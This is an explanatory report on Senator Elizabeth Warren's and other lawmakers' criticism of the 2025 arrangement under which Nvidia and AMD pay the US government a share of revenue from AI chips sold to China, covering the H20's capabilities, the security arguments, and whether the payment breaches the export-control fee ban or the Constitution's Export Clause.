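# Elizabeth Warren's criticism of the Nvidia and AMD export revenue-sharing deal

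## What did Nvidia, AMD and the Trump administration agree to in August 2025?

In August 2025 President Donald Trump announced that two American chip designers, Nvidia and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), would pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain artificial intelligence chips sold to China. In return the government would allow the sales, which it had stopped in April. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, is the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party) of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. She and five other senators objected to the deal in a letter dated 15 August.

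### Export licenses and the chips made for China

An export license is the government's permission to sell a controlled product to a given foreign buyer or country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants or refuses these licenses under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which governs exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS has considerable discretion and can attach conditions, for instance on how the buyer installs and uses the product. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), licensing guidance sometimes lets BIS judge applications case by case, as it did when it approved the two chips in the August deal.

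Both chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which can perform the many simultaneous calculations needed to build and run AI systems. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most capable GPUs and the machines for making them. The stated aims were to keep China from obtaining advanced computing and to slow its efforts to build a chip industry that needs no foreign suppliers. The first aim reflects concern about China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which its armed forces draw on commercial technology. A GPU sold to an internet company might therefore be used for military work, and the Congressional Research Service notes that BIS has had trouble inspecting licensed buyers in China.

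Nvidia responded to each round of rules with a new chip that fell just within them. After the 2022 controls covered its leading AI chips, the A100 and H100, it released the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, with slower connections between GPUs (400 gigabytes per second instead of 600). In 2023 BIS rewrote the limits to count a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, roughly its computing power per unit of area, which brought the A800 and H800 under control too. Nvidia then announced the H20, an H100 with fewer processing cores but very fast memory, which suits inference (running an AI model that has already been trained). AMD likewise tailored its counterpart, the MI308, to the earlier American rules (Gordon, 2025, *U.S.-China chip war*).

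### From the April halt to the August announcement

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a license to send the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which chips exchange data) or a combination of the two, according to Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* for the three months to October 2025. The earlier limits on processing power had not covered either kind of bandwidth. AMD's MI308 came under the same kind of control.

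This was formally a license requirement, not a ban, but sales stopped because no licenses were being issued. Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use, in a quarter when it had still sold $4.6 billion of the chip. AMD (2025) put its inventory and related charges at about $800 million. Both companies now held chips designed for China that they could not sell there, which helps explain why they might accept 85 percent of the revenue.

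Nvidia announced the reversal in a blog post on 14 July, writing that the government had assured it "that licenses will be granted" (Fortune, 2025). AMD expected licenses for its MI308 chip too. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a trade agreement with China on rare earth magnets, which American carmakers and defense firms need and China had been holding back. He also gave a commercial reason, that the United States should sell China enough for Chinese developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack". Neither explanation involved a payment. Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher at the Futurum Group whom Gordon interviewed, saw the 15 percent as an add-on to a decision the administration had already made for the sake of the trade talks.

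Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump on Wednesday 6 August, and on Friday the Commerce Department began issuing H20 licenses. The Financial Times first reported the revenue share on Sunday 10 August, two days after licensing began. The same day, Lowenkron and Sasso (2025), in *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue*, cited an unnamed person familiar with the matter, who confirmed that Nvidia would pay the US government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China, and AMD the same share of its MI308 revenue.

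Trump confirmed the arrangement at a press conference on Monday 11 August. According to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025), he said he had first wanted 20 percent in exchange for the licenses and credited Huang with negotiating it down to 15. This is one side's account of a private conversation. Trump also called the H20 "obsolete". Nvidia declined to discuss the terms, but said it follows government rules for its business abroad and had not shipped an H20 to China for months. AMD did not immediately reply.

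### What the administration left open

The percentage was almost the only term that officials stated clearly. They did not say which law allowed the government to take a share of a company's export revenue, and lawyers and lawmakers quickly asked whether any law did, because both ECRA and the Constitution restrict charges on exports. Officials also did not explain whether the companies would pay BIS or the Treasury, when payment would be due, or who would audit the sales. They did not settle what the money was for, either.

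On 12 August the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, told reporters that "the legality of it, the mechanics of it, is still being ironed out" by the Commerce Department, the trade news service Export Compliance Daily reported in *White House*. The department and BIS had not answered the service's repeated requests for comment. Leavitt presented the deal as one of Trump's efforts to get good terms for the American taxpayer, which is a general purpose rather than a specific use for the money. By then the Commerce Department was already issuing licenses, even though it was still working out whether and how it could collect on them. More than a month later, on 19 September, the Congressional Research Service still treated the government's authority to receive the proceeds as a matter for Congress to examine, "depending on the facts as they continue to emerge".

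Officials talked about repeating the arrangement even though its legal basis was uncertain. Leavitt said that it applied to two companies for now but could perhaps extend to others. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent compared the deal to a trial release of software on Bloomberg Television: "Now that we have the model and the beta test, why not expand it?" The analysts Gordon consulted were more inclined to see the deal as a one-off product of the negotiations with Beijing.

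The government published no regulation codifying the agreement in the months that the companies' filings cover. On 27 August, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that the government had voiced an "expectation" of receiving 15 percent but had published no rule requiring it (Fortune, 2025). In a filing quoted by Capital Brief (2025), the company warned that any request for a percentage of revenue might expose it to lawsuits, raise its costs and help competitors who faced no such demand. In its quarterly report to October, Nvidia repeated that no regulation existed but wrote that officials now expected "15% or more". Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), which went to investors in February, stated that the government "did not publish a regulation codifying such requirement".

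Trump spoke of a deal, and the Congressional Research Service wrote that BIS had approved the chips under terms that gave the government 15 percent of the proceeds. Nvidia, which held licenses, acknowledged only that officials had expressed an expectation. The company was better placed than most to know what the licenses required, but it also had good reason not to describe itself as bound, since a company that admits to an obligation of doubtful legality invites questions from its shareholders. Without the texts of the licenses, which would settle the point, it is safest to say that the government announced a 15 percent share as the price of the licenses and that Nvidia never publicly accepted a legal duty to pay it.

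### What the companies sold and what they paid

An estimate that circulated in August 2025 put the government's likely revenue at about $2 billion, which at 15 percent implies sales of a little over $13 billion. That was plausible at the time, because Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that the April halt cut short, and three more quarters like it would have been enough. Nvidia was more cautious and left the H20 out of its forecast for the following quarter, although it thought it might ship between $2 billion and $5 billion worth if political tensions eased, according to Capital Brief.

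Nvidia recorded no H20 sales to China in the quarter to July 2025. It had earned about $50 million under the August licenses by its November filing, and its annual report puts the total at about $60 million. In the autumn of 2025, Nvidia's quarterly revenue was $57.0 billion, or roughly $60 million every two and a half hours.

Chinese government opposition explains much of the weak sales. In August, Chinese officials warned companies doing government-related work against using Nvidia's chips. Regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained security risks, after an American official had suggested building location tracking into chips to catch smugglers. An account tied to state television told readers they could choose not to buy the chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any hidden means of control. Wang had predicted that private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent would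 buy anyway because they needed the chips, but the sales figures contradicted this.

Nvidia shipped no data center chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H20, to China between late January and late April 2026, according to its quarterly report for that period. Nvidia reported that such shipments made up less than 1 percent of its data center revenue in the next three months. That figure also covers the more powerful H200, which the administration had by then cleared on separate terms with a 25 percent charge, so it cannot simply be added to the H20 total.

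AMD reported about $390 million in MI308 revenue from China for the last quarter of 2025, more than six times Nvidia's total under its August licenses. Few people predicted this in August, when most of the attention went to Nvidia. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in February 2026 that customers had placed the orders earlier in 2025 and that the company shipped them once it had a license (Sun, 2026). She thought it prudent not to forecast more. The sales also let AMD reverse about $360 million of the charges it had taken on MI308 inventory. Both companies reported their sales in dollars, so the number of chips is not known.

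It is even less clear whether the government received any money. Nvidia's annual report, in discussing the August licenses, describes the officials' expectation but mentions no payment. Su said at a conference on 4 December 2025 that AMD had licenses for some MI308 chips and was prepared to pay the 15 percent if it shipped them, according to *AMD chief says company ready to pay 15 per cent tax* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). AMD shipped them and booked the revenue in the quarter that ended on 27 December. Based on Su's statement, it should have owed the government about $58.5 million, but there is no public confirmation that it paid.

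Nvidia's share at the same rate would have been about $9 million. If both companies had paid in full on these sales, the government would have collected about $67.5 million, or about 3 percent of the $2 billion forecast.

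## Why did Warren say the deal sold national security?

Warren and five other Senate Democrats wrote to Trump on 15 August, four days after he confirmed the deal. The others were Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader, and Mark Warner, Jack Reed, Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons, who held senior posts on the intelligence, armed services, foreign relations and defense spending panels. The senators accused Trump of negotiating away a military advantage for "in effect, a commission on a sale" to the country's main competitor, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Top Senate Democrats Warn Trump AI Chip Deal with China* (2025).

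The senators argued that the American military depends on having better technology than its adversaries, and that the United States has kept its lead partly by refusing to sell them that technology. They warned that advanced AI chips could help China with hypersonic weapons, military communications, surveillance and battlefield decision-making. Charging companies to sell such chips "blatantly violates the purpose of export control laws", they wrote, as quoted in The Hill's *Senate Democrats urge Trump to walk back Nvidia, AMD deal*. They also doubted that the fee was legal.

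In much of the letter, the senators requested information by 22 August. Hansen, a reporter for the trade publication MeriTalk, gives the fullest account of their questions. They wanted to know which companies had negotiated the 15 percent rate and which might get similar terms later. They asked what laws and other factors the negotiators had considered, and who had decided that the arrangement complied with American laws and international obligations. They also asked how the government would collect the money and what it would spend it on.

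No public reply from the administration to the senators has come to light. On 11 September, fifteen House Democrats were still asking for a briefing on the deal's details and legal basis, in a letter released by the Office of Representative Linda Sánchez (2025). The administration may have answered the senators privately, but none of them appears to have announced it.

Warren also does not appear to have made her own statement about the payment that August, so the "commission" line comes from all six senators. Her own view of the chip sales is easier to establish because she had been writing about them since the winter.

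### Warren's opposition before the payment

In February 2025 Warren and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, pressed Howard Lutnick, then the nominee for commerce secretary, to tighten chip controls. She wrote to him again, alone, in a letter dated 15 April (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She had read reports that the Commerce Department had paused a plan to restrict the H20 after Nvidia's chief executive attended a dinner with Trump, and she urged Lutnick to go ahead with it. The government had already done so, telling Nvidia about the new license requirement on 9 April.

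In April, Warren based her case on who was buying H20 chips and how many. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth, which she put at more than a million chips, far more AI chips than China could make itself. She wrote that some of these companies had well-documented ties to the Chinese military. She also criticized the Biden administration, which had barred exports of the high-bandwidth memory used in chips like the H20 but "did not finish the job" by restricting the chips themselves.

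She also argued that Nvidia was serving Chinese customers at the expense of American startups, which could not get enough chips. This is a reasonable worry about new production, since making H20s takes components and factory time that Nvidia could use for other chips. It applies much less to the H20s that Nvidia had already built and could not sell after the April halt.

When the administration allowed H20 sales to resume in July, Warren said it had "rightfully banned" the chip only three months before, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elizabeth Warren Slams Nvidia, Trump Administration Over Resumed H20 Chip Sales* (2025). On 28 July she joined Schumer, Warner, Reed and Coons in a letter to Lutnick. The senators conceded that the H20 and MI308 differed in capability from the most advanced chips, but wrote that both gave China abilities its own chips could not. They objected to treating technological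 advantages "as if they are concessions in a trade negotiation", according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Top Senate Democrats Sound Alarm on Administration’s Decision* (2025).

Warren already opposed the licenses in July, when for two weeks nobody had publicly mentioned a payment and, as far as she knew, the licenses were free. The August letter repeated her objection that the chips would strengthen China's military and AI industry. It added that a payment does not make a chip less dangerous and gives the government a reason to approve sales it should refuse. The objections to the chips and to the payment need to be assessed separately, because someone who thinks the H20 is harmless could still object to the payment.

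### How capable is the H20?

Trump called the H20 "obsolete" and said China already had it in a "different form". His AI adviser, David Sacks, had called it "heavily deprecated" in July, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers, Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* (2025). Whether they were right depends on what the chip is used for.

Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, so computing speed matters most. When a finished model runs, memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chip reads from memory, often limits how fast it can go, because the chip has to read much of the model to produce each new piece of text. The H200 has over six times the H20's processing power, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. But the H20's memory bandwidth is about 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the restricted H100.

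Twenty former officials and policy analysts drew on this contrast in a 28 July letter to Lutnick, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025). They wrote that the H20 outperforms the H100 at inference. Inference had become more important since the arrival of reasoning models, such as R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which work through a problem at length before answering and so need far more computing to produce each answer.

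In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, Leicht gives a better defense of the sales than calling the chip "obsolete". Leicht argues that a country that can import only H20s lacks the hardware to build a competitive frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). The H20 is a chip for deploying AI, and earlier American policy had aimed to stop China from developing frontier AI, not from using AI in general. Banning the H20 would therefore signal to Beijing that the United States had widened its aims.

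Deploying AI models has become harder to separate from developing them. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argues that running models now helps advance them, through reasoning and automated AI research. There is also some evidence that Chinese companies have trained models on H20s. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick on 18 July that Tencent had reportedly used them to train its Hunyuan-Large model. In the letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), he reasoned that the project almost certainly needed a cluster with more than 200 petaflops (200 quadrillion calculations per second). A cluster that size would take about 4,550 H20s, at roughly 44 trillion calculations per second each, and would meet the American definition of a supercomputer, which triggers separate export restrictions.

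Moolenaar and the former officials both rely on one analysis for their technical case, the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*. Tim Fist, who co-wrote it, also signed the officials' letter. The agreement between the two letters is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks. The basic specifications are not seriously disputed, but the Tencent example rests on a report and an estimate of the cluster's size.

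Moolenaar argued that the H20 should be compared with the chips Chinese companies could make in quantity. By that measure he considered it far superior, particularly in memory. Officials who called it outdated were comparing it with the chips available to American companies. A Commerce Department under secretary had estimated that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. The Institute for Progress put Chinese orders for the H20 at more than 1.3 million, over six times as many. Sales of the H20 could therefore add greatly to China's supply even if the chip was two generations behind those available to American companies.

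### Would the Chinese military benefit?

Nvidia denied this. A spokesperson said the H20 "does not enhance anyone's military capabilities" and that the US government had "full visibility and authority over every H20 transaction" (Combs, 2025, *Nvidia defends H20 GPU sales to China amid criticism from Democratic senators*). But the government can see a sale without knowing how the buyer later uses the chip, which BIS has struggled to check. The H20 can run a model that analyzes surveillance footage as readily as one that recommends products, so such an absolute denial is hard to accept.

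The former officials expected the Chinese armed forces to use H20s for autonomous weapons, surveillance and battlefield decisions. They cited China's policy of military-civil fusion and an American government statement that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. This makes military use likely, but neither they nor Warren, in her April letter, identified a weapon or military unit that used H20s. They also did not estimate how much the Chinese military would gain from having more H20s, which a licensing official would need to know.

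The Commerce Department replied to the July criticism that H20s had "flowed freely into China" under Biden, and that the Trump administration was the first to require a license. China therefore already had a large stock. The reported orders imply a price of about $12,300 per chip. At that price, the $4.6 billion of H20s that Nvidia sold in the quarter of the April halt would be roughly 370,000 chips, and the $60 million it earned under the August licenses would be about 4,900. That is enough for one cluster of the size Moolenaar described, but it added little to what Chinese companies had. AMD's sales of the MI308 were larger. When the senators wrote in August, they had good reason to expect more sales of both chips.

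### The case for keeping Chinese developers on American chips

Nvidia and the administration also argued that selling the H20 would make the United States safer. Programmers write software for a particular family of chips, and moving it to another is slow and expensive. If Chinese developers keep using Nvidia's chips, Huawei has fewer customers, and so less money and feedback to improve its own. "We don't want to create demand for Huawei", Sacks said in July. In a statement quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*, Nvidia compared the situation to 5G, the mobile network technology in which it said America had lost its leadership.

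Combs cites some support for this, a report by the investment bank Jefferies which found that strict American controls had prompted China to build up its own chipmaking. Moolenaar answered that Huawei made too few chips for Chinese buyers to simply switch to it. He also feared that China would use H20s to build free AI models that the rest of the world would adopt, so American chips would help make Chinese AI the global standard. He proposed a moving limit, set slightly above what Chinese chipmakers could achieve, rather than a total ban.

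Moolenaar's answer is convincing for 2025, when Huawei could not have filled the gap. It is less convincing over ten years, because Huawei's output would presumably grow faster in a protected market. But the administration's argument also works only if Beijing lets Chinese companies stay dependent on an American supplier, and that same August Chinese officials were telling them to avoid the H20. If China plans to replace Nvidia regardless of U.S. policy, the sales give it computing power in the meantime and do little to keep its companies buying from Nvidia in the long run.

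### Can a payment offset the risk?

Even a reader who accepts the case for selling the H20 may wonder what the 15 percent was for. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on Moolenaar's committee, said that if the sales endangered national security, the government should prohibit them, not make money from them. The House Democrats who wrote in September said that if the chips posed an unacceptable risk, "there is no percentage of sales" that could justify it. But if the chips are harmless, the government has no security reason to control them and so no license to charge for. Trump's description of the H20 as obsolete makes the payment harder to explain, because it removes the reason for the restriction he was charging Nvidia to lift.

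The dilemma is somewhat oversimplified, since few exports are entirely dangerous or entirely safe. Gresser (2025), in *‘Export control’ decisions ought to be made on ‘national security’ grounds*, describes licensing as a series of complex judgments in which officials weigh the help to an adversary against the harm to American companies and their research. A chip might carry a moderate risk that is worth taking. A charge could then conceivably help national security, for example by paying for inspections of Chinese data centers or by making the chips so expensive that China bought fewer.

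The August deal had neither feature, as far as anyone outside the administration could tell. Officials named no security purpose for the money. A 15 percent share of revenue might lead Nvidia to raise its prices, but Nvidia could also absorb it and ship just as many chips. Limits on quantity or on the kinds of buyer would address the danger directly, and the government could impose them without taking any of the revenue. The senators' criticism holds up well on this point, whatever one thinks of the H20.

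It is less clear that the government sold the licenses for the money, since officials had promised them in July and tied them to Chinese rare earth magnets. Trump, however, described the exchange much as the senators did. He said he had told Nvidia's chief executive that the company should pay the country something "because I'm giving you a release". The administration may have traded the same concession twice, first to Beijing and then to Nvidia.

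### A reason to approve the next sale

The senators' comparison was damaging because an agent on commission earns nothing unless the sale goes through. Peter Harrell, a national security official under Biden, said the deal created "perverse budgetary incentives" for agencies to issue harmful licenses "because they want the cash". Moolenaar likewise warned against a precedent that would encourage the government to license technology that improved China's AI.

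Gresser, a former US trade official at the Progressive Policy Institute, thought the incentive could lead officials to approve a dangerous export because it paid, or to hold back a safe one until the company offered a share of the revenue. BIS decided 37,943 license applications in the 2023 fiscal year, covering $26.7 billion of exports. A 15 percent charge on all those exports would have raised about $4 billion, and every applicant would have had to wonder whether a refusal was about security or money.

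This forecast of how officials would behave is plausible but hard to test on the August deal. The decision to license the H20 came before the payment, so the revenue cannot have caused it. The expected $2 billion was also tiny compared with annual federal revenue of around $5 trillion. Career staff at BIS were hardly seeking the money, since some of them, including lawyers, learned of the arrangement from the news, according to Export Compliance Daily. Any temptation lay with the president, who could present the money as a personal success in bargaining. On the day he confirmed the deal, Trump said he might also let Nvidia sell China a reduced version of Blackwell, its most advanced line of chips, and that he expected Nvidia's chief executive to come back to discuss it.

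## Was the payment an illegal fee or an export tax?

In their August letter, the six senators warned that collecting the 15 percent might violate federal statutes "and possibly the Constitution", according to a summary by the Office of Senator Mark Warner. They quoted ECRA's ban on fees for license applications, according to Nextgov's *Senate Democrats decry Trump decision to allow advanced chip sales to China* (2025). The fifteen House Democrats who wrote in September were blunter, calling the promised payments "unlawful under both the spirit and letter of the law" in the letter from the Office of Representative Linda Sánchez. They relied on both the fee ban and the Export Clause, the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

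A charge can break one of these rules without breaking the other. The fee ban covers only charges connected to a license application, wherever the goods come from, while the Export Clause covers only taxes on goods leaving an American state, whether or not they need a license.

### Is a share of sales a license fee?

Under 50 U.S.C. 4815(c), "no fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of an application for an export license (U.S. Code, 2023). The ban is a single sentence and makes no exception for companies willing to pay.

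Dong (2026) argues in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that a percentage of revenue is plainly a fee in this sense, because the companies would pay it on the sales that the licenses authorize. Dong, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, wants injured companies to sue, so the article argues for one side. But its main evidence is Trump's own account of asking Nvidia for money in return for the licenses.

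The government could answer that the ban covers only fees for filing an application, not later payments. The provision sits in a section on licensing procedure, just after a passage urging the Commerce Department to decide most applications within 30 days. Under the 15 percent deal, a company would owe money only after BIS granted it a license and it sold chips.

That reading is possible but strange, because it would stop BIS from charging an exporter $500 to open a file while letting the president charge $150 million for the result. The words "in connection with" also suggest that Congress meant to cover more than the filing. It is still uncertain how a judge would read them. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (March 2026) found no court decision interpreting the provision.

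The uncertainty matters more than usual because ECRA shields BIS from ordinary lawsuits. Dong proposes using an exception that applies when an agency plainly exceeds its powers and violates a "specific prohibition" that is "clear and mandatory". The plaintiffs in two earlier challenges to BIS's authority could not point to such a prohibition. The fee ban fits that description much better, but a challenger would have to show that it clearly covers a share of revenue. The government might therefore win just by offering a reasonable reading under which it does not.

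### What the Export Clause forbids

The Export Clause reads, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Southern delegates insisted on it at the Constitutional Convention of 1787 because their states exported the most and feared that a northern majority would tax them. *Trafigura Trading v. United States* (Ho, 2022), a federal appeals court opinion, recounts two compromises that the Convention rejected. One would have allowed export taxes by a supermajority vote, and the other would have allowed them for regulating trade but not for raising revenue. The second rejection makes it harder to defend the 15 percent payment as a tool of security policy, because the delegates considered an exception for regulation and left it out.

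Most of the case law concerns charges on things connected to exporting rather than on the goods themselves. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Thames and Mersey Marine Insurance Company, Limited, v. United States* (1915), an insurer challenged a stamp tax on policies covering cargo at sea. The Court held that the tax was so closely related to the "process of exporting" that it was in substance a tax on exportation, because merchants could not in practice export without insurance. A license is even harder to do without, since shipping a controlled chip without one is illegal.

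Eighty years later, in *United States v. International Business Machines Corp* (1996), the government asked the U.S. Supreme Court to overturn that precedent and lost. The case concerned a tax on premiums paid to foreign insurers. The Court held that a tax on goods in export transit is invalid even if it applies equally to other goods. The ruling did not bar ordinary taxes that apply before export begins, such as an excise on all tobacco or cheese, even if some is later exported. But the Court repeated an older test under which the clause also forbids duties imposed on goods because of their "exportation or intended exportation".

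### Could the government call it a user fee?

The clause does allow a user fee, a charge for a government service that roughly matches the service's cost or the payer's use of it. The model is a nineteenth-century case about export tobacco, which was exempt from a federal excise. To prevent fraud, exporters had to buy a stamp for each package, first at 25 cents and later at 10. The Court upheld the charge because it was modest and did not vary with the quantity or value of the tobacco.

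Even a small charge for a service that exporters use can fail this test, as the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998) shows. Shippers paid 0.125 percent of the value of their cargo into a fund for maintaining the harbors they used. The Court unanimously struck down the charge as applied to exports because the value of a cargo is a poor guide to how much harbor service it needs. It held that a user fee must "fairly match" the exporter's use of the service. On $1 billion of goods, the harbor charge came to $1.25 million. The 15 percent chip charge would be 120 times as much, or $150 million.

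In the Trafigura case, an oil trader had paid more than $4 million on about 50 million exported barrels, or 8 or 9 cents a barrel. The money went to a fund for cleaning up oil spills and related research. Ho drew two requirements for a fee from the Supreme Court's decisions. It cannot depend on the quantity or value of the exports, and it must match a service the exporter receives. The oil charge failed both. One of the three judges agreed only with the result and another dissented, which weakens the opinion as authority. The Department of Justice also disagreed with parts of it but chose not to ask the Supreme Court to review the case.

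The 15 percent payment is hard to justify as a fee. Reviewing a license for $1 million of chips might take BIS as much work as reviewing one for $1 billion, yet the first company would owe $150,000 and the second $150 million. The administration also never identified a service that the money would pay for.

The government might argue that the license Nvidia received was more valuable than any inspection, just as the tobacco stamp was worth buying because it spared the exporter a tax. But if permission to export counted as a service, the government could turn any export tax into a user fee by requiring a license first. Calling the payment a user fee to avoid the Constitution's ban on export taxes would also strengthen the statutory case against it, because ECRA forbids BIS to charge a fee for handling a license application.

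### Can a president impose a tax?

Dong adds an objection that the senators are not reported to have made. The Constitution gives Congress the power to lay taxes and duties. The Supreme Court has read the general statute on agency fees as allowing agencies to charge for specific services but not to raise general revenue. If the 15 percent was a tax, the president needed a law authorizing it, and officials never named one.

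This objection does not depend on where the chips were when Nvidia sold them. Congress could address the other two objections by repealing the fee ban and giving the president clear authority to charge for licenses, but it could not authorize a tax that the Export Clause forbids.

### The chips come from Taiwan

The best reply to the Export Clause objection is that a manufacturer in Taiwan makes the H20, and Nvidia can ship it to China without bringing it to the United States. It is hard to describe such a chip as exported from California, even if Nvidia designed it there. Dong concedes that some decisions suggest the clause covers only goods shipped from the United States, and that the Supreme Court has not squarely settled the point.

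For the H20, this reply may be enough to defeat the constitutional objection the senators had in mind, so they were right to say "possibly". The House Democrats thought it "crystal clear" that the deal was unlawful, but they did not address the problem in their letter.

The argument that the chips are made abroad doesn't affect the fee ban, though. ECRA covers foreign-made goods if they contain more than a minimal amount of American content, and it regulates shipments between foreign countries as well as exports from the United States. Nvidia needed a license for the H20 wherever the chip was made, and the ban applies to applications for such licenses. The argument also doesn't resolve the objection that only Congress can tax.

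### The companies agreed to pay

Another defense is that nobody was taxed, because Nvidia and AMD agreed to a deal. The Hill noted at the time that it was unclear whether the arrangement would count as a formal fee or tax.

The companies' agreement is a weak defense on its own. Anyone who pays an application fee agrees to it in the sense that they would rather have the license than the money, so an exception for willing applicants would leave little of the ban. The ban also protects people outside the deal, above all the public, which has an interest in BIS deciding on security grounds. On the constitutional question, the U.S. Supreme Court looks at how a charge operates, not what it is called. An export tax is not voluntary just because a company could avoid it by not exporting.

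The defense would be stronger if the licenses were valid whether or not the companies paid, because the government might then have asked for a contribution rather than charged a fee. Nvidia's reference to an "expectation" fits that reading, but Trump's account does not. Only the licenses, which are unpublished, could settle the question.

### How the 25 percent arrangement changed the legal question

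Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the government would let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers and take a 25 percent cut. This time the administration published rules, dividing the arrangement between two that both took effect on 15 January 2026.

The first came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which until then had presumed that it would deny a license to send such chips to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth. The presumption of denial still applied to chips shipped to China from outside the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States also had to check every shipment before export, although it could test a representative sample instead of every chip.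 A company that wanted the easier review therefore had to send its chips made in Taiwan to the United States first.

The second was a presidential proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), published in the Federal Register. It put a 25 percent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. It exempted chips for American data centers, repairs, research, startups, consumer products, industry, public bodies, and other uses the commerce secretary thinks will strengthen the domestic supply chain.

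The tariff seems likely to apply to few chips that stay in the country. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* says the duty covers products not intended for use in the United States. Covington's client note *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) says chips arriving for the required tests would presumably be subject to the tariff first. The proclamation also rules out drawback, the refund that importers can otherwise claim when they send goods abroad again, so the government keeps its 25 percent after the chips leave for China.

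If Nvidia sold $1 billion of H20s and shipped them to China from Taiwan, the August deal would give the government $150 million. The fee ban is the stronger objection in this case because the president tied the payment to the licenses and had no other law to collect it under. The Export Clause may not apply to chips that never entered the United States.

Suppose Nvidia brings $1 billion of H200s to the United States for testing and then sends them to China. If customs values the chips at their sale price, the tariff yields $250 million. The government has a better defense against the fee ban here, because it collects the money as an import duty under a separate statute and the BIS rule does not mention payment. But the Export Clause objection is much stronger, because the government can no longer reply that the chips ship from Taiwan.

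The better answer to the fee ban, that the duty is separate from the license, may still fail. Dong calls the separation "formal, not functional", because companies must still pay the duty to enter the licensing channel and the government has only changed where it collects the money. The Congressional Research Service also thinks that "in connection with" could cover a charge under another statute. But it notes that the tariff might fall on some chips for domestic use, and that a company could avoid it by making its chips in the United States and exporting them from there. How much these differences would help in court would depend on whether any such chips exist.

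The same fact is central to the Export Clause question. The government would argue that the tariff applies to an import, before any export has begun, and that the Supreme Court permits ordinary taxes at that stage. But those taxes applied to both exported and domestic goods, while this tariff exempts nearly every chip that stays in the country, so it looks like a duty imposed because of "intended exportation". The user fee defense is no stronger than before, because the charge is again based on value and a private laboratory does the testing.

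### Does Section 232 allow this tariff?

The tariff must also be justified under Section 232 itself. The proclamation says that the United States fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it requires, and that dependence on foreign suppliers threatens its security. A tariff might reduce that dependence by making imported chips more expensive and domestic factories more attractive. It is hard to see how taxing chips on their way to China would do the same, especially when BIS is the reason they pass through the United States. The timing does not help the case either, because the commerce secretary sent Trump the report on which the tariff rests on 22 December, two weeks after Trump had announced the 25 percent.

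The administration has precedent for using the statute to raise money. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that the power to adjust imports includes charging license fees on them. Courts have also tended to defer to presidents on tariffs, though the Congressional Research Service warns that a 2024 decision, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, may have made them less likely to do so.

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs. The ruling left the chip tariff in place because, unlike other Trump tariffs, it relies on Section 232, which the Court said does authorize duties. The Court did not decide whether a duty aimed at chips in transit "adjusts" imports, and a duty that Section 232 allows could still violate the Export Clause. The ruling also makes it harder for the administration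 to use emergency powers to justify the 15 percent deal, which had no declared legal basis.

### Who could bring the case to court?

A plaintiff needs standing, the legal right to sue, which requires a concrete injury that the challenged act caused and that a court can remedy. The obvious plaintiffs are the companies that pay. In the harbor and oil cases, exporters paid the charges and then sued for refunds. They could do so safely because they did not need a discretionary license for their next shipment. If Nvidia or AMD won, the government could refuse further licenses, and the company would lose the 75 or 85 percent of revenue it had been keeping.

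Dong therefore looks to others: cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers, American AI developers whose Chinese rivals would get better chips, and buyers who might wait longer or pay more for Nvidia's products. Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei have perhaps the simplest claim, since the licenses let a competitor into their market.

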